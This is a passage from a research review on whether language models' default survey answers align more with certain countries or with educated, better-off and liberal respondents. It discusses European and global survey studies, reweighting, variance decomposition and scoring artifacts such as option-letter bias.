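| **Country matters, and low-paid people match better** | | | |
| Rich country | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.708 |
| Poor country | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.632 |

A researcher who has only national averages can't tell why a model matches people in a rich country better than people in a poorer one. Nationality may make no difference, and the rich country may score higher only because more of its people are well paid. Or the model may match low-paid people better in both countries, and the rich country may score higher for some other reason, such as its language or religion.

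The same problem affects the Western account, since Canada might score higher than Egypt only because it has more secular graduates. The weak result for national schooling is also poor evidence that an individual's education doesn't matter. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that averaging within countries hides much disagreement, and Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that the national level may be too simple for studying how models match people's values.

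The country comparisons described here average together people with different levels of education, although the survey data would allow researchers to separate them. The World Values Survey interviews more than 1,000 people in each country, with samples designed to represent different levels of education. Researchers could therefore score a model against Egyptian graduates and Egyptian early school leavers separately, instead of using one Egyptian average.

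## Which explains more in the same respondents, country or social position?

Wightman and colleagues found that, across 30 countries, a person's country predicts how well a model matches their opinions at least as well as 15 other facts about them combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and those 15 facts together predict the match much better than either does alone, so neither can replace the other as an explanation.

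The result has important limits. Ideology was not one of the 15 facts, and country mattered much less on questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which also covers political and social issues.

### How the European study worked

The respondents took part in the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which ran in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. It covers people aged 15 and over who live in private households. Wightman and colleagues weighted each national sample to correct for people who are less likely to take part. They did not weight countries by population, because a few large countries would then have largely determined the results.

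They used all 47 questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. Of these, 21 describe an imaginary person, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and ask how much that person is like the respondent. The rest ask about trust in other people, income differences, gay rights, European unification, climate change, and relations between men and women.

The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as two of the ten because the researchers ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. The prompts were in English and named no country or type of person, so the answers are the models' defaults. The researchers left out eight questions that at least one model refused on all 20 attempts. They then scored each respondent's alignment with each model, which produced about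 half a million scores.

The models did not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeatedly redrew each model's answers from its 20 replies to see how much this mattered. Some overall scores varied a good deal, with DeepSeek V4's ranging from about 0.59 to 0.65. But the differences between groups of respondents stayed much the same, so they are more dependable than the scores.

### Gaps between groups and between countries

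These are some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models:

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the best- and worst-matched countries | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and the worst-matched denominations (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household's income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

Scores also rose with income and education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and people with a doctorate. They were higher for people in white-collar jobs and people who grew up in families without money troubles, and below average for the unemployed. Santurkar and colleagues found the same pattern for text-davinci-003 among Americans, and it now appears in newer models and in many countries. The study included no base models, however, so its results can't show whether post-training produced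 the pattern.

A few results fit less well with the idea that models match a prosperous, educated class. People on farms or in the countryside matched 0.0145 above average, better than people in cities, suburbs or small towns. People who spend hardly any time online matched better than moderate users.

Gaps like these mix social and national differences. Protestants are common in Scandinavia, where the models match people's opinions well, and Eastern Orthodox Christians are common in Bulgaria, where the models match them badly. Country could therefore explain most of the gap between the two denominations, or religion could explain part of the gap between the countries.

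The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is wider than the gap within any of the 15 characteristics, but this comparison somewhat favours country. The best and worst of 30 countries will tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of a few levels of household comfort, even if country matters no more than comfort does. Across the ten models, the standard deviation of the country averages is about 0.025, so two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.03, which is less than the gap between the most and least comfortable households.

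Whether country or financial position matters more for two particular people depends heavily on which countries they come from. If the country and financial gaps add up, a Swede who is struggling financially would still match the models about 0.05 better than a financially comfortable Bulgarian. Between two countries with a typical difference, the comfortable person would usually match the models better.

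The study is good evidence that country matters, but most of the differences it measured are within the West as Durmus and colleagues defined it, which includes all of Europe and so both Sweden and Bulgaria. The closest it comes to testing Westernness is its comparison of family backgrounds. People with a Western migration background matched slightly better than average and those with a non-Western one slightly worse, but the gap was only 0.0068.

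### Making the countries socially alike

Sweden might match better than Bulgaria only because more Swedes are well educated and well paid. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that all 30 countries had roughly the same social make-up as the whole sample. If a country has more graduates than the sample as a whole, each of its graduates counts for less and each early school leaver counts for more. The weight is

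**weight = survey weight ÷ estimated probability that someone with these characteristics lives in that country**

The invented rich and poor countries from the discussion of national averages scored 0.708 and 0.632. With equal numbers of well-paid and low-paid people in each country, both would average 0.670 if only pay mattered, and the gap would disappear. If country mattered and low-paid people matched better, the same change would move the averages to 0.720 and 0.620, and the gap would widen.

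In the real data, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. The table gives the standard deviation of the 30 country averages for four of the models.

| Model | Before reweighting | After reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | 1% |

Mistral Large had the largest reduction of the ten models. For six of the ten, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

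There were large social differences between the countries before the reweighting. When the researchers trained a program to predict where people live from the 15 characteristics, its first guess was right 35 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a random guess among 30 countries. The reweighting removed most of these differences but changed the scores little.

Reweighting can't remove every difference between countries' respondents. Religious denomination remained noticeably unbalanced, since a country with very few Muslims or Protestants has too few people to give the extra weight to. The researchers also had to limit the weights of people who were very unusual for their country, which affected 4.6 percent of respondents. Depending on how they did this, Israel's average was either about 0.02 below the overall mean or close to it, but the general order of the countries stayed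 the same. Religion could still account for some of the remaining gaps between countries, but the evidence is fairly strong that differences in education, income and occupation do not account for most of them.

### How much each one explains

Wightman and colleagues then compared how well country, the 15 characteristics, and the two together predicted individual scores. For the characteristics, they used linear regression, which adds up separate effects, and gradient-boosted trees, which can also capture effects that depend on one another, such as a degree mattering only among religious people. The figures below are for respondents not used to fit the models.

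| What they predicted from | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15–22% for the other eight |
| The 15 characteristics alone | About the same as country alone, or less |
| Both | From 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

Country explains 27.8 percent of the variance in individual scores for Claude Opus 4.6, more than for any other model, yet two people from the same country would still typically differ by more than two national averages do. The country averages for this model have a standard deviation of 0.0315. For country to explain 27.8 percent of the variance, individual scores must have a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, because (0.0315 ÷ 0.06)² is about 0.28.

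The three sets of predictions also make it possible to separate what country and the characteristics each contribute from what they have in common:

**unique to country = both − characteristics alone**

**unique to the characteristics = both − country alone**

**shared = country alone + characteristics alone − both**

For Claude Opus 4.7, country and social characteristics are almost entirely separate influences. Together they explain 42.8 percent, and country alone explains at most 22 percent, so the characteristics add at least 20.8 points. The characteristics alone did no better than country alone, so they also explain at most about 22 percent, and country adds at least about 20.8 points. The shared part therefore can't be much more than 22 + 22 − 42.8, or 1.2 points.

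The division is less even for some other models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the characteristics add at most 15 points to country's 27.8, because no model's total exceeds 42.8. For DeepSeek V4, they add between 6 and 13 points.

The results for Mistral Large are unusual. Country explains only 7.3 percent for this model, so if the characteristics explain no more than that, the two together should explain at most about 15 percent. They actually explain at least 27.8 percent. Mistral Large is also the only model for which the boosted trees did clearly better than regression, so unusual combinations of characteristics must matter a lot. It often answers at the midpoint of the scale, so its scores may partly measure how extreme people's answers are rather than what they think.

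For the other models, looking for combinations improved the predictions only a little. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the social differences are probably much the same across Europe. If so, the extra match that comes with a doctorate or a comfortable income is about as large in Bulgaria as in Sweden, and it adds to any difference between the countries themselves. This supports the claim that models match educated and better-off people "wherever they live", at least within Europe, but not the claim that nationality stops mattering.

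The comparison overstates how much social position explains in one way and may understate it in others. Education, income and occupation are only some of the 15 characteristics, which also include gender, generation, religion, political interest and time spent online. Those three alone would explain no more than the full list, which only matched country. However, income is missing for 21 percent of respondents and occupation for 12 percent, while everyone's country is known exactly. The survey also records income as a rank within the respondent's own country. A household in the top tenth in Bulgaria may have much less money than one in the top tenth in Sweden, and any effect of that difference counts towards country.

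Even with nationality and all the other predictors included, between 57 and 72 percent of the variance in how well a model matches each person's opinions remains unexplained.

### Basic values and opinions on issues

The result depends on which questions are scored. The 21 descriptions of imaginary people are a shortened version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure basic values such as security, tradition, success and independence. When Wightman and colleagues scored people on these questions alone, country explained much less of the variance for both OpenAI models, both DeepSeek models and both versions of Mistral Medium. For those six models, country also explained much less than the 15 characteristics did. Country remained far ahead of the characteristics only for Claude Opus 4.6.

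A score based on 21 answers is noisier than one based on 45, so it is harder to predict. But noise should weaken both sets of predictors, and here country's predictive power fell relative to that of the characteristics.

The researchers suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. A Hungarian and a Dutch person may both care about treating people equally, for example, and still disagree about whether gay couples should adopt. A model that favours adoption will match the Dutch person better on that issue while matching both equally well on the underlying value. The full set of questions, where country matters more, is the better guide to whether a chatbot will agree with people about politics, but its result should not be quoted as a finding about their deepest values.

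The choice of survey questions also complicates comparisons with other studies. The values map that Tao and colleagues used relies on questions about abortion, homosexuality and religion, which tend to separate countries. A survey with more questions about ambition or helpfulness would probably make models look less tied to particular nations.

### Ideology was a question, not a predictor

The survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Wightman and colleagues treated this as one of the 47 opinions on which to compare people with models, and not as a fact that might predict the match. It then dropped out of the main analysis, because at least one model refused to place itself on all 20 attempts. (Nearly 15 percent of the human respondents didn't answer it either.)

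So the study compares country with social characteristics but leaves out ideology, the trait with the largest gap in OpinionQA. This omission probably leads it to understate how much personal characteristics can explain. It may also lead it to overstate country's own contribution, since a country could match the models well because it has more liberals.

Researchers could easily add the left-right question as a sixteenth characteristic because the main scores don't include it. It would still overlap somewhat with the questions on gay rights and income differences.

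There are hints of what such a test might find. The models matched religious people's opinions less closely than non-religious people's, and Wightman and colleagues suspect that this reflects traditional or conservative views. Several questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most models either support equality or refuse to answer. The researchers think the same questions might explain why women matched slightly better than men.

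### Do people themselves differ more by country?

A model's answers can match some groups better than others only if the groups answer differently, so it helps to know whether people's answers vary more with country or with social position.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared country and social position using World Values Survey data from 59 countries. They looked for pairs of groups that differed in exactly one respect. For instance, highly educated women in Egypt and in the United States would differ only in country, while highly educated and less educated women in Egypt would differ only in education. For each pair, they measured the difference between the two groups' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the groups split identically over the options and grows as they differ. Unlike the alignment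 score, it ignores the order of the options.

| What differed between the two groups | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

If you picked one pair that differed in country and another that differed in education, the country pair would be further apart about 82 percent of the time. The figure is 85 percent when the second pair differs in income instead.

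The true advantage of country may be even larger than the table shows. Some groups had little more than ten people, and two groups that small will differ by chance even if they come from the same population. These chance differences probably inflate every figure in the table and make up a larger share of the small ones.

Still, the analysis is a limited test of the two explanations because it compares country with one characteristic at a time, never with education, income and ideology combined. It also describes people, not models, and a model could give answers whose popularity differs little between countries but a lot between social classes. Jian and colleagues do show that, worldwide, people's answers vary more between countries than between levels of education. That makes the European result less surprising and suggests that country would matter at least as much in a global sample.

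The older dispute about whether values vary more within or between nations turns on the same question. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large sets of data, each with a different way of measuring values:

| Data | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey (students and teachers) | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 19, all European | 42,359 |
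| World Values Survey | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity looked likely to be a value that people share within a culture but that differs between cultures. They concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines people's values.

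*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) replied that culture belongs to groups, so differences between individuals are the wrong place to look for it. The researchers averaged World Values Survey answers within towns and regions, and found that nations then accounted for most of the remaining variation. Adding religion, language, ethnicity or social and demographic categories explained almost nothing more.

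These findings can be reconciled, because how much country explains depends largely on whether a study compares people or places. If country accounts for 10 percent of the variance between individuals and personal differences account for the other 90, averaging the answers of 100 people in each town divides the personal variance by 100, from 90 to 0.9. The country variance stays at 10, because everyone in a town shares a country. Country then accounts for 10 ÷ 10.9, or 92 percent, of the variance between towns.

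The same arithmetic applies to language models. Studies that compare models with national averages have already removed the personal variation, so country is bound to look important in them. Wightman and colleagues scored individuals, which is the harder test for country, and it still held its own on the full set of questions. On the 21 questions about basic values it mostly did not, as Fischer and Schwartz would have predicted. (The European part of their data came from the same questionnaire.)

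But in the European results, social categories still added at least 20 points beyond nation for Claude Opus 4.7. Akaliyski and colleagues claimed that social categories add nothing once you know the nation. Their claim was about averages and people's values, so these results don't refute it, but it can't be applied to how well a model matches individuals.

### Evidence from Egypt and Chile

A few tests outside Europe record both country and social position. Two of the most relevant steer the model, so they test imitation rather than default answers.

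In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) paired Egyptian and American respondents to the World Values Survey who had the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which left 303 profiles per country. The researchers described each person, including where they lived, to four models and asked the models to answer 30 questions as that person would. The score below gives partial credit for near misses, and 100 is a perfect match.

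| Model | Egypt | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 46.3 | 63.1 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.9 | 55.5 |
| AceGPT Chat | 47.8 | 52.8 |
| Average | 47.2 | 59.1 |

Matching serves the same purpose as the reweighting in the European study, and a clear country gap again remains. Even AceGPT, which its developers had adapted for Arabic, imitated Americans better.

The size of the gap is less trustworthy. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to see how well the models could tell the two cultures apart, so they left out every case in which the Egyptian and the matching American had given the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, this leaves only pairs in which one person said yes and the other no, so a model that gives both the same answer must be right about one and wrong about the other. Any tendency to answer like the American therefore lowers its score for the Egyptian.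 Including the shared answers would raise both scores and narrow the gap.

The models also imitated people better the higher their education and social class, averaged over Egyptians and Americans. This agrees with the European gradient, but the combined averages don't show whether the gradient was equally steep in each country.

In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) tested how well four models could predict the votes and abortion views of Chileans and Americans. The models received a description of each person, including political orientation and party. The models did better with Americans. Llama-13B, the best overall, correctly predicted 88 percent of American presidential votes and 69 percent of Chilean ones. On abortion it was right for 61 percent of Americans and 52 percent of Chileans.

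Some people are harder to predict than others whatever you know about them, so the researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the survey answers and used its accuracy as a ceiling. Llama-13B's accuracy was 96 percent of that ceiling for American votes and 77 percent for Chilean ones. The ceiling is rough because they tested the statistical model on the same people they had trained it on, so it could have partly memorized their answers. Its accuracy on Chilean views on abortion was 97 percent, which is high enough to suggest memorization.

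They then checked, separately in each country, which people Llama-13B predicted correctly. The table shows how much each characteristic multiplied the odds of a correct prediction, with the others held constant.

| Comparison | Chile | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high education | 0.60 | No clear effect |
| Low rather than high income | No clear effect | 0.61 |
| Left-wing rather than no political identity | 3.0 | 2.9 |
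| Right-wing rather than no political identity | 3.2 | No clear effect |

Political identity mattered most in both countries. Of the measures of social position, income made a difference in the United States and education did in the other country. The American sample had only 660 people after the researchers removed incomplete records, so it could easily have missed an effect of education.

That last result does not support the claim that models match liberals, because the prompt stated each person's politics and a committed voter is easier to predict than an uncommitted one. Right-wing Chileans were just as predictable as left-wing ones, although a model could predict both perfectly and still answer like only one of them by default. Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the country gap to training data centred on the United States. That is plausible for a test that depends on information about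 Chilean politics, but it is much less informative about whose opinions the models express.

Jian and colleagues also steered the models in their own experiments, telling nine open models to answer as, say, a young woman from Ethiopia. They found that the models imitated people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect imitation, the gap between the best- and worst-imitated country ranged from 0.096 to 0.140 across models.

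A version of the European test that uses models' default answers could be run for Africa, Latin America or the Arab world with existing surveys. Wightman and colleagues suggest two regional surveys, the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro, which record people's circumstances as well as their opinions. Until someone does this, the finding that country and social position matter about equally has been shown only for Europe, where countries differ less than they do in the world as a whole.

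## Are education, income and ideology one explanation or three?

In many Western countries, education and income now push people's politics in opposite directions. Education, income and ideology therefore lead to different predictions about how a model will answer, and the effect of one can hide the effect of another or be mistaken for it.

### Graduates lean left, high earners less so

*Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) uses surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies. It takes the share of the most educated tenth of voters who chose a left-wing party and subtracts the share among everyone else, then does the same for the highest-earning tenth. The averages cover 12 countries with long records and are adjusted for other differences between voters, such as age and religion.

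| Period | Most educated tenth | Highest-earning tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −15 points | −15 points |
| Late 2010s | +10 points | About −10 points |

The education gap moved by about five points a decade, so no single event explains it. Gethin and colleagues connect the change to the growing importance of issues such as migration, the environment and gender. In the 1960s, a party's position on these issues was not correlated with how educated its voters were, but by the 2010s the correlation was nearly 0.5. Parties that favoured free markets attracted high earners throughout. The World Inequality Report 2026, from WID.world, describes the same split and gives teachers and nurses as examples of voters with degrees, fairly low incomes and left-wing politics.

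There are exceptions. The education gap had not reversed in Portugal or Ireland, and some evidence suggests that most of the richest 5 percent of voters in the United States have backed Democrats in several elections since 2010.

Educated people tend to earn more, so comparing income groups partly means comparing education groups. Without the adjustments, the income gap in the late 2010s was only about −5 points, because many high earners had degrees and voted as graduates do. Alignment scores could mislead in the same way. The top income bracket in OpinionQA matched text-davinci-003 slightly better than the bottom one (by 0.016), but this could be because more of its members had degrees. Among people with equal schooling, high earners might match no better than others, or even worse. Wightman and colleagues included income and education in the same regressions, but they report how much all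 15 characteristics explain together, not what income adds at a given level of education.

### What models say about spending and taxes

If models matched the opinions of high earners as such, you would expect them to be cool towards redistribution. Aldahoul and colleagues provide a rough test, because they placed models on each issue separately, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Counting the 39 models in their 2022 results gives this:

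| Issue | Left of strong Democrats | Level with strong Democrats | Between the two | Right of strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 36 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Health care | 35 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Climate | 32 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Abortion | 17 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Police | 16 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Guns | 4 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Immigration | 2 | 20 | 16 | 1 |

The models were about as far left on health care as on any subject, and the health care questions include whether to cover all Americans under one public programme. Most models were also to the left of strong Democrats on welfare in the 2024 survey. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models reflect the economic interests of the well-off.

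A model can be to the left of strong Democrats on average and still agree with most of them on every question. If 85 percent of strong Democrats support each of several proposals, a model that supports every proposal will score to the left of the group's average.

Taxes are a partial exception. In the 2024 survey, the median voter was at 0.08 on taxes, close to strong Democrats. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT 5.4 were also at 0.08, and Grok 4 was well to the right at 0.71. That is the nearest these results come to the opinions you might expect of high earners. But the tax score combines several proposals, so it doesn't show whether a model opposes higher taxes on the rich in particular.

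The results don't fit graduates especially well either. Educated voters differ from others mainly on social and cultural issues, so a model that shared their views should lean left more reliably on abortion and immigration than on spending, but the models leaned left more reliably on spending. They also don't match strong Democrats on every issue, since 20 of the 39 were to the right of the median voter on guns. Aldahoul and colleagues say that most models fall between the parties on immigration too, but about half of them matched strong Democrats to two decimal places.

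The test may also rest on a wrong assumption about rich people. *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* proposes that people give more weight to their values, and less to their material interests, as their incomes rise. On this theory, some people vote left because they are rich enough to put their values first, and more rich people than poor people vote against their own material interests. A model that favoured public health care could then still match many rich liberals, but it would match them because they are liberal, and it would match poor liberals too.

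A more direct test would compare how closely models match each income group on economic questions alone. If high earners match the models better only because of their education or social views, their advantage should shrink or reverse on those questions.

### Education may work through opinions

Education could predict how well a model matches people's opinions without having any influence separate from ideology. If graduates are more often liberal, and a model matches liberals better at every level of education, then ideology mediates the effect of education. Internet freedom may similarly mediate the effect of national income.

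Here is an invented example with 100 graduates and 100 other people, all of them either liberal or conservative:

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.720 (70 people) | 0.660 (30 people) | 0.702 |
| Non-graduates | 0.720 (30 people) | 0.660 (70 people) | 0.678 |
| Education gap | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |

Graduates score 0.024 higher than non-graduates, but the gap disappears among people with the same ideology. The overall gap equals the difference in the share of liberals between graduates and non-graduates (0.40) multiplied by the difference in score between liberals and conservatives (0.060).

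The same arithmetic limits how much of the education gap ideology can explain in OpinionQA. With text-davinci-003, the gap between the best- and worst-matched ideological groups was 0.060, and the gap between postgraduates and people who left high school early was 0.032. If schooling made no difference among people who describe their politics in the same way, at least 53 percent of the early leavers (0.032 ÷ 0.060) would have to change their ideological label to match the postgraduates' mix. American postgraduates are more liberal than early leavers, but almost certainly not by that much. The calculation averages group scores, which works here because text-davinci-003 nearly always put all its weight on one answer.

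Self-described ideology probably accounts for only part of the education gap, but that doesn't prove that education matters in its own right. Two people who both call themselves moderate can disagree about a great deal, and the one with a doctorate may hold more liberal views on the survey's questions. Because self-description is a crude measure of ideology, controlling for it will leave some of the education gap in place even if differences in opinion account for all of it.

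If education predicted the match only because educated people support left-wing parties, the education gap should be small in Portugal and Ireland. Wightman and colleagues concluded that social differences in the match are probably much the same across Europe, but an analysis of 30 countries together could easily miss two exceptions. According to Gethin and colleagues, Portuguese and Irish parties are also the least divided over social and cultural issues, so educated people there could hold liberal views that don't show up in their votes.

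Even if ideology completely mediated the education gap, the model's answers would still match graduates' opinions more often than those of less educated people. The explanation would change, though, and so would the prediction for conservative graduates, whose opinions should match the model's answers no better than those of other conservatives.

The table also can't show what causes what. Education may make people more liberal, liberal teenagers may be more likely to go to university, or a prosperous childhood may lead to both.

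### Ideology has a built-in advantage

Ideology is likely to predict alignment better than nationality because of how ideology is measured, which has little to do with models. Suppose a model supports all ten policies in a survey. A person's alignment score is then the share of the ten that they support. If you call people liberal when they support at least seven, liberals will always match the model better, because the label and the score are based on the same answers. Nationality doesn't have this advantage, since you can record it without asking about people's opinions.

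A large ideology gap shows that the model is towards one end of the political range. If the model had supported five of the policies and opposed the other five, liberals and conservatives might have scored the same. But the gap can't show that ideology is a deeper cause of the match than nationality, since "the model matches liberals because it gives liberal answers" is closer to a description than an explanation.

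Measuring ideology by self-placement or by questions on other subjects would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because people's opinions on one issue help predict their opinions on others.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) has a similar problem, though it measures people's approval of AI answers on 20 political issues. Approval depended more on the political context, including whether the person and the model were on the same side, than on age, sex, ethnicity or employment. We would expect people to prefer answers they agree with. The regression also left out education and income, so it cannot show how those would have compared.

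Self-placement is also difficult to use because left and right don't mean the same thing everywhere. The labels work fairly well in Western democracies, where Gethin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between where a party's voters place themselves and the party's position in its published programme. But in some formerly communist countries, people who call themselves left-wing may be attached to the old order and hold quite traditional views. A study of Europe would have to let the effect of self-placement differ between countries.

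A single left-right score can also hide differences within a model's politics. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from Congress, the models were mostly moderate on the dimension that separates the two parties, but liberal on a second one that political scientists usually associate with civil rights. The moderate scores may not reflect moderate views, because a bill's description often doesn't reveal which side is liberal, and haphazard votes also produce moderate scores.

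### Class and country as one process

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, the political scientists behind the values map, have a theory that would make the two accounts of language models seem more compatible. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argue that economic development changes values in a fairly predictable way. As people move from farms to factories, religious authority weakens and values become more secular. When a country then grows prosperous and most of its jobs are in services, more people can take their survival for granted, spend longer in school and have more independence at work. They come to care less about security and conformity, and more about autonomy, tolerance and having a say.

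The theory applies within countries as well as between them. Prosperous, educated people in a poor country should be further along the same path than others in that country, and the average person in a rich country should be further along than the average person in a poor one. Inglehart also argued that people form their basic values while growing up, so a country's values change mostly as younger generations replace older ones.

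If this is right, models could match both Westerners and educated, better-off people because they match the opinions of people whose lives have been secure. The professor in Lagos would share some of those opinions because of schooling, and the Danish warehouse worker would share some because of growing up in a rich country.

Some of the evidence fits. Language models better match the opinions of Europeans who grew up without money troubles, and national income was an important predictor in Qi and colleagues' regression.

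The main reply is that equally rich countries still have different values, depending on their religious and political history. Inglehart himself did much to establish this. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker accounted for economic development and still found different values in historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian societies, and in countries with a communist past. The United States, for example, is much more religious than most equally rich countries. Inglehart and Baker also found that Catholics and Protestants in the same country tended to have more in common with each other than with members of their own church abroad. This suggests that national institutions such as schools pass on a religious heritage even to people who don't share the religion.

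Qi and colleagues' regression also gives this reply some support, since being Western still mattered slightly at equal national income. But "Western" is a crude stand-in for history. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), for instance, counts every European Union country as Western, which groups mainly Orthodox Bulgaria, the worst match in the European study, with historically Protestant Sweden, the best match.

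The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to make them socially alike. If prosperity affected the match only through people's own circumstances, the gaps should have shrunk considerably. Prosperity could still matter, because living in a rich and secure country may change the values of everyone there, including people who are badly off. Reweighting the samples doesn't remove differences in national wealth, such as the one between Bulgaria and Sweden.

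The survey measures income as a rank within each country, so income can hardly overlap with country. The small overlap between country and social characteristics in the European results is therefore weaker evidence for two separate causes than it looks.

Another objection to the theory concerns the survey questions behind it. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods warned in 2016 that the World Values Survey's value scales may not be comparable between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, some of the apparent path from traditional to self-expressive values could reflect differences in how people understand the questions.

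### Regressions that could separate the explanations

Telling these explanations apart would take individual alignment scores from many countries, and a series of regressions that starts with something like this:

**score = country + a × education + b × income**

Here a is the effect of education among people with the same income in the same country, and b is the effect of income among people with the same education. If b were zero or negative, any tendency of models to match better-off people would be a by-product of those people's schooling. Income would need to be measured in money, adjusted for prices, rather than as a rank within each country.

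The second step is to add left-right self-placement. A large fall in *a* would suggest that education works mainly through ideology. If the differences between countries shrank, that would suggest that some countries match better because they have more liberals.

The third step replaces the separate figure for each country with traits such as national income, average schooling and religious tradition, plus a remainder for what they don't explain. If prosperity is the common cause, national income should account for most of the differences between countries. If history matters independently, countries with the same income but different traditions should still score differently. This step needs a worldwide survey, because thirty European countries are too few to separate the effects of many national traits that tend to go together.

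It would be worth testing education, income and ideology on economic and social questions separately, since education and income may have opposite effects on economic questions but not on social ones.

Researchers have run parts of this. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) comes closest to the second step. It holds country constant and uses nearly the right predictors, namely education, household income rank, left-right placement, age and gender. But it used them to predict how people in the European Social Survey answered 42 questions, not how well a model matched those people. For the typical question, the correlation between predicted and actual answers within a country was 0.21, so all five traits together explained only about 4 percent of the variance. A score averaged over dozens of questions should be easier to predict, because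 much of the noise in single answers cancels out.

| Step | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate education from income | Wightman and colleagues | Separate effects for each trait, and income in money |
| Add ideology | *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* | Any comparison with a model's default answers |
| Separate prosperity from tradition | Qi and colleagues | Individual scores, religious tradition and newer models |

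None of these studies combines the three steps. The first two need no new survey, because the European Social Survey already records left-right placement and Wightman and colleagues have published their code. However, income in monetary amounts would have to come from another source.

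## Could the survey method produce the pattern?

The survey method probably produces part of the pattern. A weakness in the usual scoring is the most likely reason that base models seemed to match poorer Americans, and it may explain the similar result for reward models. It does not explain the liberal lean of recent assistants, which persists when researchers reorder the options, reword the questions or replay real conversations. But how far left a model appears depends a good deal on which questions researchers ask.

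### Answering by letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise the most damaging objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. As in OpinionQA, the researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

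All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and the smaller ones strongly favoured whichever option was labelled A. Post-training did not remove the bias. To correct for it, the researchers asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. A model that always chose A 70 percent of the time would answer "yes" 70 percent of the time when "yes" was A and 30 percent when "no" was A, which averages to an even split.

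The base models' corrected answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were usually still more even than the public's. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

This matters because a model that answers evenly gets a high score with any group whose own answers are fairly even. Here are two models scored against the invented liberals and conservatives from the first section:

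| Model's answers | Liberals (60/25/10/5) | Conservatives (15/25/30/30) |
|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.700 | 0.917 |
| 28/26/24/22 | 0.733 | 0.883 |

The first model's answers reflect no view, yet they seem to match conservatives far better than liberals. The second model leans slightly towards the answer liberals choose most often, but it still scores 0.150 higher with conservatives than with liberals.

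Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect in the polls behind OpinionQA and in the international surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. Groups whose answers were spread more evenly across the options got higher scores, especially after the correction for option order. In the American polls, answers were most even among people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and least even among widowed people and those aged 65 and over. Santurkar and colleagues had reported the former groups as the best matched and the latter as the worst.

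### Which results it explains

Base models' tendency to spread their answers evenly across the options is the best available explanation for their match with poorer Americans. It also explains why all four base models in OpinionQA matched moderates best. The match with people who left school early may have the same cause, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't name schooling among their examples. Base models are also sensitive to wording, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites researchers who could not assess the models' politics by survey for that reason.

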